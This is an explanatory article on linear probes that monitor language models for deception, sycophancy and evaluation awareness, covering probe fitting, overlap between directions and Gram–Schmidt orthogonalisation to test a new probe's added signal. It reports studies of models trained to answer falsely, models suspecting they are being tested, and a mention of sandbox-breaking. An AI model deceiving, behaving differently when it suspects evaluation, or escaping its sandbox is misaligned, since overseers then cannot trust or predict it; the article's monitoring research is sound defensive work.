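# Orthogonalising linear probe directions and testing whether a new probe adds signal

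## Linear probes and the problem of redundant directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, or of a language model's response to it, from the numbers the model computes internally while processing that text. It multiplies those numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results. Researchers train probes to detect deception, sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer) and other behaviours that a reader of the output alone may miss. Each probe's weights define a single direction in the space of the model's internal states. Two probes trained for different behaviours can therefore point in nearly the same direction, and the newer one may then add little to what the older one already measures. Determining whether it adds anything involves geometry, statistics and experiments on the model itself.

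### From texts to scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries, so an activation is a vector in 4,096-dimensional space.

Training a probe requires labelled texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used pairs of texts in which one exhibits the behaviour and the other does not. Their deception data start from 306 true statements. They put each statement in two versions of a conversation, one with an instruction that makes the assistant honest and one with an instruction that makes it deceptive. After the instruction, a user asks for a fact, and the assistant replies with the statement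 minus its last five words, so the reply could still end truthfully or falsely. They keep only the activations at the tokens of this shortened reply, which is identical in both versions. The instruction contains the label, so a probe trained on its tokens could learn to detect little more than the word "deceptive".

In their sycophancy pairs, by contrast, a professor makes a claim, such as that Bishkek is in Germany, and asks for the assistant's view. The reply either agrees or places the city in Kyrgyzstan, and only the reply's tokens count. In 29% of the non-sycophantic replies, the assistant agrees with a professor who is right, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement will score those replies wrongly. Such choices determine what the label isolates, and therefore what the resulting direction can mean.

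Given an activation x, a weight vector w and a constant b, the score is

s(x) = w·x + b

where w·x is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries: (3, 4)·(2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. A text has many tokens and needs one score. One option is to use the last token only, another is to average over tokens, and a third is to learn a weight for each token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define their basic linear probe by averaging w·x over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives the same number as scoring the average activation. They add the constant, pass the total through the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold.

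The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so neither the constant b nor the length of w affects the AUROC. For a given way of pooling tokens, it therefore measures the quality of w's direction.

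In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) obtained AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for detecting deception in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on unrelated chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses, but they judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

### Lengths, angles and shared parts

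The length of w doesn't affect the ranking, so researchers usually scale w to length one and call the result the probe direction.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Square root of a vector's dot product with itself | (3, 4) has length 5; (0.6, 0.8) points the same way with length 1 |
| Cosine similarity | Dot product of two directions of length one; 1 is the same direction, 0 a right angle | (0.6, 0.8)·(1, 0) = 0.6 |
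| Span | All vectors obtainable by adding multiples of the given directions | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span every vector ending in 0: (2, −5, 0) is inside, (2, −5, 1) outside |
| Projection | The part of a vector that lies within a span; for one direction u of length one, (v·u)u | (3, 4) projected onto (1, 0) is (3, 0) |
| Remainder | What is left after subtracting the projection | (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4) |
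| Retained share | Squared length of the remainder divided by that of the original | 16/25 = 0.64 |
| Principal components | Mutually perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in order of variance | For (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first is (1, 0), with 18 of the 20 units of squared length |
| Effective rank | Number of components needed to account for a stated share of the variance or squared length | For the same four vectors, 1 at a 90% share and 2 at 95% |

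### Three ways to fit a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. Average the activations of the texts with the behaviour, average those without it, and subtract:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Computing a probe direction as the difference between two average activations requires no training. On paired data, whatever the two members of each pair share cancels out. The method does not account for how widely the activations scatter around the two averages.

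A second method corrects for that scatter by multiplying the same difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, a table that records how the entries of the activation vary together among texts with the same label:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. Suppose that activations have two entries, that the class averages differ by 1 in the first entry and not at all in the second, and that within each class both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference in means is (1, 0), and the corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second entry can't separate the classes on its own, but it shares much of the first entry's noise, so subtracting a multiple of it removes some of that noise. If the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88, and the cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.78. However,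 the covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For 4,096 entries it holds about 8.4 million distinct numbers, far more than a few hundred texts can reliably determine, so practitioners have to stabilise it before inverting it, for instance by adding a constant to its diagonal.

Logistic regression makes no separate estimate of averages or covariance. With labels y of 1 or 0 and p = σ(w·x + b) as the predicted probability of the behaviour, it searches for the w and b that minimise

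−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

(here Σᵢ is a sum over the training texts). The bracket penalises confident mistakes heavily, so texts near the boundary or on the wrong side of it influence the weights most. The last term penalises long weight vectors. Without it, the weights would grow without limit whenever the training data are perfectly separable, which happens easily with thousands of dimensions and few texts. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses this method and takes the weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes, as the sycophancy direction.

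Directions from different methods can be in different units, and they need to be converted to the same units before their cosine similarity is computed. Bajwa and Poesio, like many others, rescale every entry of the activations to mean zero and variance one before running logistic regression, so the resulting weights apply to the rescaled activations. Dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its entry converts the weights back to the original units.

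The difference in means joins the centres of the two groups, the covariance correction tilts that line to account for the groups' shape, and logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the labels. None is best for every purpose. Earlier work had suggested that logistic regression gives better detectors, while the difference in means gives better directions for steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio found this pattern for deception and for awareness of high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy. They tested only one model, with eight billion parameters, and attribute the reversal partly to the data, so their result casts doubt on a general rule but doesn't establish a new one.

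### When a team trains a third probe

A team that already has probes for deception and sycophancy might train another for evaluation awareness, the model's internal representation that it is under test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that linear probes can extract such a representation. The team might want this probe because, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and the company says this makes their behaviour in real-world settings harder to predict.

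Suppose the new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out texts. It may still add little signal, because the old deception probe might reach 0.93 on the same evaluation labels, since staged scenarios that tempt a model to deceive also tend to look like tests.

Laboratories run into this problem because they can easily add more probes. The model computes its activations anyway, so an extra linear probe requires little more than a dot product per token. Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues work, has deployed probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, and their experiments pair a probe with a language-model classifier that handles only the uncertain cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything cyber-related to a second classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists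 probes for three categories of cyber misuse. During that model's training, Anthropic also monitored deception, reward hacking and evaluation awareness side by side, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts) rather than probes trained on labels. Each added probe brings its own false alarms. Ten probes with independent errors and a 1% false-alarm rate each would together flag almost 10% of innocent texts.

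A new probe can differ from existing probes in three ways. Its direction can be geometrically new, its score can add information about the label, and the model can use its direction separately. A probe can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others.

The quickest check for redundancy is geometric. The team takes its probe directions in a fixed order and subtracts from each its projection onto the span of the earlier ones, a procedure called sequential orthogonalisation here. The arithmetic is the standard Gram–Schmidt process, but no single publication appears to name and describe the whole sequence, from subtraction to tests of novelty, as a method for probes. *GEMS* (2026) uses a similar method, applying Gram–Schmidt to three steering vectors so that a model can be steered along all three at once.

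Whether probe directions look geometrically redundant depends heavily on how they were fitted. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), probes for six properties of a model's processing were almost perpendicular in all five models examined, with no cosine similarity above 0.25 in absolute value and an average below 0.06. Yet a single principal component explained 68–97% of the variance in the raw differences in means for those properties, apparently because they shared a signal that someone had modified the prompt. Using differences in means instead of trained probes would therefore have led a team to conclude that the six properties were largely one thing. The cosine similarities also compare each probe at its own best layer. Where those layers differ, a low value is weaker evidence that the properties are distinct, because a model may encode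 the same property along different directions at different layers.

A new probe's added signal is the gain in held-out prediction when its score is added to the earlier probes' scores. Making the new direction orthogonal to the earlier ones does not guarantee any gain. In the two-entry example above, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.8 within each class because the activations vary along both directions together. The second entry has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by itself but improves prediction when combined with the first.

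A direction orthogonal to an existing probe can still measure the same concept. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes restricted to a single direction lost 20–40% of the deception signal, while classifiers using three to five directions recovered AUROCs above 0.90. If deception is spread across several directions in this way, a new probe orthogonal to the team's deception probe may be measuring another part of deception, so it could add signal and still be labelled as the wrong concept.

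Whether the model uses the direction separately is a causal question, which predictive accuracy cannot answer. It can be tested with steering or with ablation, which removes the component of an activation along a direction while the model runs. These tests are needed because a probe picks up whatever correlates with the label, including patterns that have no effect on the output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines the extreme case of ordinary least-squares probes fitted without any penalty on the weights. Their weight was concentrated on low-variance directions whose covariance with the target was no larger than sampling error would produce and did not reappear in a fresh sample of prompts. Swapping activations between runs along those directions did not change the output as it should have if the network relied on them. Such a noise direction could easily pass a geometric test of novelty,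 since it has no systematic relation to the earlier probes. Penalising the weights is an obvious precaution, but the paper's argument does not establish that a penalised probe will find the directions the network uses.

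## Why directions for different behaviours overlap

A high cosine similarity between two probe directions can come from the model or from how the probes were built, and the similarity alone can't distinguish the two. The model may represent the two behaviours in similar ways, in which case other teams should find the overlap too. Alternatively, the comparison texts, the labels or the fitting method may have put the same component into both directions, in which case a team that used different ones would not find the overlap.

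### A shared comparison set

Suppose that a team computes two directions as differences in means and, to save work, uses one set of ordinary texts as the comparison for both. Let a and b be the average activations for the two behaviours, and c the average for the shared controls. The directions are a − c and b − c. If a, b and c are mutually perpendicular and all have length r, then

(a − c)·(b − c) = a·b − a·c − c·b + c·c = r²

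Each direction has squared length r² + r² = 2r², so the cosine similarity is r²/2r² = 1/2. The behaviours are unrelated, and the overlap comes entirely from the −c in both directions. Orthogonalising one direction against the other would remove a quarter of its squared length. With ten such behaviours and one control set, a single component would account for 55% of the squared length of all ten directions, and the team could easily mistake it for a general factor of bad behaviour.

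Average activations in a real model are not perpendicular, because they share a large component whatever the text. But subtracting this component from a, b and c leaves their differences unchanged, so only the remainders need to be perpendicular. The overlap then depends on how far the controls deviate from the shared component. If the remainders have length 1 for the behaviours and length g for the controls, and are all perpendicular, the cosine similarity between the directions is g²/(1 + g²), which is 0.2 for g = 0.5 and 0.8 for g = 2. If the controls are all short factual answers and the behaviours appear in long conversations, every direction will partly measure the length and style of the text.

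Sampling error has the same effect even when the controls are typical. The average of a few hundred texts differs from the true average by a random vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors from independent samples are nearly perpendicular, provided the activations don't vary mainly along a few directions. Samples of equal size also give errors of about equal length. If two sets of randomly chosen texts stood in for the behaviours and shared a control set, their directions would therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so zero is the wrong baseline for such a comparison. Bajwa and Poesio's deception and sycophancy data avoid the problem because each behaviour has its own comparison texts.

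### Labels that occur together

Overlap also arises when texts that show one behaviour tend to show another. Suppose that deception shifts the activation by u and evaluation awareness shifts it by v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, and that evaluation awareness is present in 80% of the deceptive texts and 20% of the honest ones. The difference in means for deception is then u + (0.8 − 0.2)v = u + 0.6v. If each label applies to half of the texts, the difference in means for evaluation awareness is v + 0.6u. These two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.88, although the model represents the two properties along perpendicular directions.

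Logistic regression can partly correct for this by using the exceptions, such as deceptive texts without evaluation awareness, but no method can correct for it if there are no exceptions. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this case perfect aliasing and studies it in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks the model for it. The model is supposed to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite bit.

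On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. Probes trained on these trials to detect each one therefore have the same activations and labels, so they are identical, with a cosine similarity of 1. If the two labels were always opposites, the weights would only change sign, and the cosine similarity would be −1. In both cases the second direction lies within the span of the first, so orthogonalising it against the first leaves a remainder of zero. Changing the order of subtraction or correcting for covariance cannot separate the true bit from the prescribed answer, because the labels don't distinguish them.

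On rival trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to exactly 1, whatever the model does. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe trained only on ally trials then scored 0.006 on rival trials, but a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so the size of the gain doesn't measure the effect of separating the labels. However, adding more ally trials would not have separated them.

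Perfect aliasing doesn't determine which of the two labels a probe will follow on new data. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally trials still ranked the truth correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Ordinary validation doesn't show which label a probe will follow, either. For one version of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes with perfect accuracy on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

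Common deception datasets come close to this limit. Where the contrast is between an honest and a deceptive instruction, the label records which instruction the model received, and researchers would like it to record whether the model lied. With equal numbers of both instructions, Jayabahu calculates that the two labels agree at a rate of

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

where d₁ and d₂ are the rates of lying under the honest and the deceptive instruction. If the model lies 5% of the time under the first and 85% under the second, the labels agree on 90% of texts. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that stated no value for the bit, so that none of them could be a lie, and probes could still tell the two instructions apart. A "deception" direction from such data may thus overlap with any other direction that responds to instructions to misbehave.

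### Broad factors shared by many traits

Some overlap would remain even with independent controls and well-chosen labels, because the representations of many traits vary along the same few directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions. They discarded responses that did not sufficiently express the role, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens. They kept full and partial role-play separate, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Then they subtracted the mean of these vectors and computed the principal components.

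Four components accounted for 70% of the variance among the vectors in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. If Llama's 377 vectors had been perpendicular and equally long, it would have taken 264 components to account for 70%.

The first component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Characters such as the bard and the trickster were at one end, and reviewers, analysts and consultants were at the other. The models' default Assistant persona was very close to the second end. Lu and colleagues defined an "Assistant Axis" by subtracting the average over fully played roles from the average for the default persona. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model.

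A shared comparison set can't explain this component, because the role vectors are averages rather than differences from a control, and subtracting their overall average removes any part that all of them share equally. Repeating the analysis with 240 character traits, each with its own prompts for and against the trait, again gave a small number of components, with four, four and seven explaining 70% of the variance. The first component ran roughly from conscientious and calm to impulsive and flippant.

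Lu and colleagues also found nearly the same role components in the base version of Gemma, which had not been trained as an assistant. They take this to suggest that the components come from the original training text. However, they gave the base model responses written by the assistant version. The wording of those responses already differed between roles, so part of the similarity may come from the texts rather than the models.

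This suggests that safety probes for two behaviours may overlap because both behaviours depart from the default persona. Overlap is especially likely if researchers elicit deception and sycophancy by asking the model to play a character. Lu and colleagues didn't compute directions for those two behaviours themselves, but in Qwen the traits nearest the Assistant end of the axis included "transparent" and "grounded", while "subversive" and "enigmatic" were at the other end.

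Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found an even stronger concentration in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. They computed each of 385 trait directions from responses that expressed opposite poles, such as joyful and miserable, again without a common control set. The first principal component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22%, and the third less than 10%. Traits such as knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy dominated the first component, and traits such as warm–cold and kind–cruel dominated the second.

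Individual pairs can overlap strongly too. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten directions, one for each pole of the Big Five personality dimensions, by contrasting responses to prompts that encouraged a trait with responses to prompts that suppressed it.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Retained share after subtracting one from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, dependable | 0.751 | 0.44 |
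| Outgoing, careless | 0.635 | 0.60 |
| Nervous, careless | 0.601 | 0.64 |
| Calm, careless | −0.714 | 0.49 |

Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe their directions as "approximately orthogonal", which is hard to reconcile with these values. They attribute the overlaps to associations in the training text, such as the stereotype that calm people are reliable. The Assistant Axis suggests another explanation. Without steering, the model scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but only 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. Calm and dependable may overlap because both describe the default persona, and careless may oppose calm because it describes a departure from that persona. The cosine similarities fit both explanations.

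The overlap had a limited effect on behaviour. Adding twice the "nervous" vector to the activations raised the score for nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8, but raised carelessness only from 2.8 to 18.2. A cosine similarity of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that steering for one trait will produce 60% of the other.

### Concepts that really are related

Geng and colleagues compared the similarities between the model's trait directions with correlations between the same traits in volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. Two traits are correlated in these ratings if characters who score high on one also tend to score high on the other. Across 73,920 pairs of traits, the similarities and the human correlations had a correlation of 0.765. It was still 0.708 without pairs from within groups of near-synonyms. Much of the overlap in the model therefore matches associations that people also make.

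The comparison is not fully independent, because the prompts used to elicit a trait named characters whom the volunteers had rated as extreme on it. Across the 385 traits, 877 different characters filled 3,850 places, so the average character was used more than four times. A character who is both cunning and cold would add some coldness to the direction for cunning, just as labels that occur together do. Geng and colleagues repeated the extraction without names for 220 traits, and the correlation was 0.635, compared with 0.775 for the same traits with names. The names seem to have contributed to the agreement, but most of it remained without them.

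When two concepts are related by definition, removing the overlap changes what the new probe measures. Suppose that in half of a team's sycophancy examples the model endorses a claim it represents as false, which shifts the activation by (1, 0), and in the other half it praises poor work, which shifts it by (0, 1). The sycophancy direction is their average, (0.5, 0.5). If the team's deception direction is (1, 0), orthogonalisation leaves (0, 0.5). The resulting "sycophancy" probe responds when the model praises poor work, but not when it endorses claims it represents as false. The discarded component may also be the one that transfers best to new data.

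An overlap can agree with human ratings and still be incorrect in this sense. If the outgoing and careless directions overlap because of a stereotype, as Feng and colleagues suggest, a carelessness probe will give false alarms on sociable but careful responses. The association isn't part of what "careless" means, even if the model learned it from its training text.

### Weights and patterns

The fitting method can create overlap or hide it. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a classifier's weights, which specify how to read a property from the data, from the activation pattern, which specifies how the data change when the property changes. The paper is about brain recordings, but the distinction applies equally to probes.

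*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates the difference with two entries:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal of interest and d is an unrelated disturbance. Subtracting the second entry from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The second entry only cancels noise, as in the earlier example of Fisher's linear discriminant, but here its weight has the same magnitude as the first entry's. The pattern is (1, 0) because a change in s affects only the first entry.

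Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations converts them into a pattern. If s and d are independent and have variance 1, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The product is then (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0), as expected. The conversion would still be necessary with a penalty that favours sparse (mostly zero) weights. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that even sparse weights may have to include the disturbance to predict as well as possible.

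For a yes-or-no label, the difference in means is proportional to the pattern, and Fisher's linear discriminant gives the weights. Comparing patterns and comparing weights can lead to opposite conclusions about overlap. The following table shows two behaviours in activations with two entries, where each entry has variance 1 within each class.

| Correlation between entries | Patterns | Cosine of patterns | Weights | Cosine of weights |
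|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1) | −0.98 |
| −0.8 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) | 0.98 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 |

In the first two rows, the behaviours change different entries, but the probes' weights are almost parallel because each probe uses the other entry to cancel noise. In the last row, the behaviours change the activation in nearly the same way, but the weights are perpendicular. Similar cancellation may explain why trained probes for six properties of a model's processing looked almost perpendicular even though one component dominated the corresponding differences in means.

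The distinction also affects what subtraction removes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) argues that removing the weight direction from the activations removes only what one detector uses, whereas removing the pattern removes the linear information itself. In the example with s and d, removing the component along (1, −1) leaves both entries equal to s/2 + d, which still contains the signal, while removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only d. Similarly, a new probe perpendicular to the old weights, such as (1, 1), gives the score s + 2d and still responds to the old behaviour, while one perpendicular to the old pattern, such as (0, 1), gives only d.

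A pattern computed as a difference in means includes whatever else differs between the two groups of texts, as in the direction u + 0.6v above, so two patterns may overlap because of the dataset. Trained weights can cancel the extra component if the data contain enough exceptions, but an overlap between weights may come from the noise.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The easiest check is usually to replace the controls. The team can split its ordinary texts at random, use one half for each behaviour and recompute the cosine similarity. This removes overlap from sampling error but not from unusual controls, since both halves are unusual in the same way. To remove that as well, the team needs comparison texts for each behaviour that match its own positive examples in topic, length and format.

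Labels that occur together require a crossed design, with texts for every combination: deceptive and aware of a test, deceptive and unaware, honest and aware, honest and unaware. If all four groups are equally large, the 0.6v in the deception direction disappears. Jayabahu crossed truth with the prescribed answer by mixing ally and rival trials, and also randomised which letter stood for which answer on each trial. In one resulting model, based on Mistral-7B, separate probes could then read the letter and the truth at the final layer, with AUROCs of 0.975 and 1.000 respectively. As a precedent, Jayabahu cites Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), who found that a truth direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with grammatical polarity, and that adding negated statements separated the two.

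Some of the groups may be hard to fill. A team that has never caught its model deceiving has no labelled examples of real deception, with or without the other behaviour. Other groups are empty by definition, because no text could show one behaviour without the other. The overlap is then part of what the concepts mean, and the team should keep it.

Subtraction is appropriate when the overlap persists with new controls and crossed labels and comes from a broad factor. The team can estimate this factor separately, for instance from default and role-played responses as Lu and colleagues did, and subtract it from every behaviour direction. A team that wants to know which behaviour is occurring has reason to do this, but a monitor that only has to detect that something is wrong may work better with the factor left in.

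Subtraction can't separate two behaviours whose labels are perfectly aliased. If the team fits both directions on the same texts, subtraction leaves nothing. If it fits them on different samples, the directions will differ slightly by chance, and the remainder will be sampling error, which can pass a geometric test of novelty.

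## How sequential orthogonalisation is done

Sequential orthogonalisation, like cosine similarity, requires directions from the same layer and in the same units. Weights that are perpendicular in one set of units are usually not perpendicular in another. Suppose the activations have two entries, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the team rescaled both to a standard deviation of 1 for training. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the rescaled units, but in the original units they become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

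The original units aren't always the better choice, because a few entries with very large values can dominate the result. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared a base model's safety direction with that of a model derived from it. In the original units, the cosine similarity for one model ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the split of the data, because of a few such entries. Retained shares computed in such units can be equally unstable.

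### The algorithm

Let w₁, …, w_K be the weight vectors in a fixed order, with the oldest or most trusted probe first and the new one last. The team should fix this order before seeing any results. For each k, it scales the weights to length one, v_k = w_k/‖w_k‖, and subtracts the projections onto the basis directions it has built so far:

r_k = v_k − (v_k·u₁)u₁ − … − (v_k·u_{k−1})u_{k−1}

The basis directions u₁, …, u_{k−1} are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The remainder r_k is perpendicular to all of them, and its squared length is the retained share, because v_k has length one. Dividing r_k by its length gives the next basis direction, u_k.

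```
basis = []
for w in weights (in the fixed order):
    v = w / length(w)
    r = v
    repeat twice:
        for u in basis:
            r = r - dot(r, u) * u
    share = dot(r, r)
    record share
    if share > minimum:
        u = r / length(r)
        add u to basis
        refit the constant and threshold for the score dot(u, x)
```

The subtraction runs twice to remove rounding errors, and the minimum keeps directions that are mostly noise out of the basis.

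The following table applies the algorithm to three directions of length one.

| Direction | Dot products with the basis so far | Remainder | Retained share | New basis direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ = (1, 0, 0) | none | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | u₁ = (1, 0, 0) |
| v₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | (0, 0.6, 0) | 0.36 | u₂ = (0, 1, 0) |
| v₃ = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.6 and 0.64 | (0, 0, 0.48) | 0.2304 | u₃ = (0, 0, 1) |

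A common mistake is to subtract the projections onto the raw directions v₁ and v₂ instead of u₁ and u₂. Since v₃·v₁ = 0.6 and v₃·v₂ = 0.864, this gives

v₃ − 0.6v₁ − 0.864v₂ = (−0.6912, 0.1216, 0.48)

The result is not perpendicular to v₁ because the raw directions overlap and the calculation subtracts their shared part twice. After rescaling, its cosine similarity with v₁ is −0.81, so the supposedly orthogonalised direction overlaps with v₁ more strongly than v₃ did. The mistake also inflates the apparent retained share from 0.23 to 0.72, which makes the probe seem to add much more new signal than it does.

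The old constant and threshold don't carry over to the new direction. Suppose the average activation is (3, 2, 1) for texts with the third behaviour and (2, 1, 0) for texts without it. Along v₃, the average scores are 3.56 and 1.84, so a threshold halfway between them is 2.7. Along u₃, the averages are 1 and 0, and a threshold of 2.7 would flag almost no texts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the midpoint between the two average scores, which is 0.5 here. A team that needs a particular false-alarm rate would instead set the threshold from the scores of ordinary texts.

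### Which probe keeps the shared part

Reversing the first two directions changes which one appears redundant. With v₂ first, v₂ keeps all its length, and the remainder of v₁ is

(1, 0, 0) − 0.8(0.8, 0.6, 0) = (0.36, −0.48, 0)

with a retained share of 0.36. The overlap between the two is symmetric, and the algorithm assigns all of it to whichever direction comes first.

The remainder of v₃ is the same in both orders, because v₁ and v₂ have the same span whichever comes first. To measure what one new probe adds to a fixed set, a team can therefore put the new probe last and ignore the order of the others. It can't use the same run to rank all its probes by novelty. In the original order, v₂ retains more than v₃, but when each probe is placed last in turn, v₁ retains 0.33, v₂ 0.13 and v₃ 0.23, so v₂ is the most redundant by this measure.

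Symmetric orthogonalisation gives no direction priority. *Centrality of Lowdin orthogonalizations* (2011) calls this kind of method "democratic", in contrast to sequential methods such as Gram–Schmidt, and traces it to Löwdin's work on electron orbits in quantum chemistry. *LOCU* (2026) gives the formula. If the columns of a matrix S are the original directions and G = SᵀS is the table of their dot products, the new directions are the columns of

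E = S G^(−1/2)

For v₁ and v₂, the results are (0.89, −0.45, 0) and (0.45, 0.89, 0). The original directions were 37° apart, and the method turns each outwards by 27° to form a right angle. A theorem by Carlson and Keller, which *Geometry of the canonical Van Vleck transformation* (2014) reproduces, shows that no other set of perpendicular unit vectors has a smaller total squared distance from the originals. The total here is 0.42, compared with 0.80 for Gram–Schmidt.

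However, this fairness makes symmetric orthogonalisation unsuitable for testing a new probe. The new version of v₂ is perpendicular to the new version of v₁, but it still has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the original v₁, the direction the team's existing probe uses. Adding a third probe would also generally change the first two, so the team would have to recalibrate every probe it had deployed. The method is better suited to displaying a set of related directions when there is no reason to put one first.

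### Small remainders

Subtraction removes the part of a new direction that earlier probes cover, but almost none of the estimation error. Suppose the error in the new direction has length 0.1 and spreads evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Ten earlier directions span ten of those dimensions, so subtracting the projection onto them removes about 0.2% of the error's squared length. If the true remainder has length 0.48, the error is about a fifth as long and does little harm. If the true remainder has length 0.1, the error is just as long. If the new probe adds no direction of its own, the remainder is entirely error.

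Rescaling then stretches signal and noise by the same factor, so an error of length 0.1 becomes a direction of length one that looks as reliable as any other. This direction also enters the basis, so the algorithm removes the component along it from every later probe. The team should therefore record the retained share before rescaling.

A retained share of 0.01 may be real if the training set is large. To check, the team can split the training texts, including the controls, in half, fit the new direction on each half, and orthogonalise both directions against the same basis. If the errors in the two halves are independent and have length e, and the true remainder has length r, the cosine similarity between the two remainders should be about r²/(r² + e²). With e = 0.1, this is 0.96 for r = 0.48, 0.5 for r = 0.1, and 0 if there is no true remainder.

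Small remainders also cause rounding problems. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits. If a remainder has length 0.001, subtraction may leave a component of about 10⁻⁷ along an earlier direction, and rescaling the remainder to length 1 enlarges that component to 10⁻⁴. A second pass subtracts it and reduces the error to the limit of the arithmetic's precision. The *double_gram_schmidt* function in the Python library ProbNum runs the whole process twice for this reason. *Reorthogonalized Block Classical Gram–Schmidt* (2011) proves that the output is close to orthogonal after a second pass, provided the remainders are not too close to zero.

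How the team writes the loop also affects how the error spreads. The classical version uses the original vector v in every dot product, while the modified version, shown in the pseudocode above, uses the current remainder r. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) shows that an error in the angle between the first two basis directions affects all later ones in the classical version, while the modified version largely keeps it from spreading. The choice matters less with a second pass. Neither the second pass nor higher precision reduces the estimation error, which comes from the texts.

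The usual check on the code is to compute the dot products of the finished directions. *GEMS*, which steers a model along three directions at once, reports average cosine similarities for its moral-reasoning and writing-style directions at three layers. These were 0.78 to 0.81 before orthogonalisation and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ afterwards. The paper summarises the result as below 10⁻⁷, which is true at two of the three layers.

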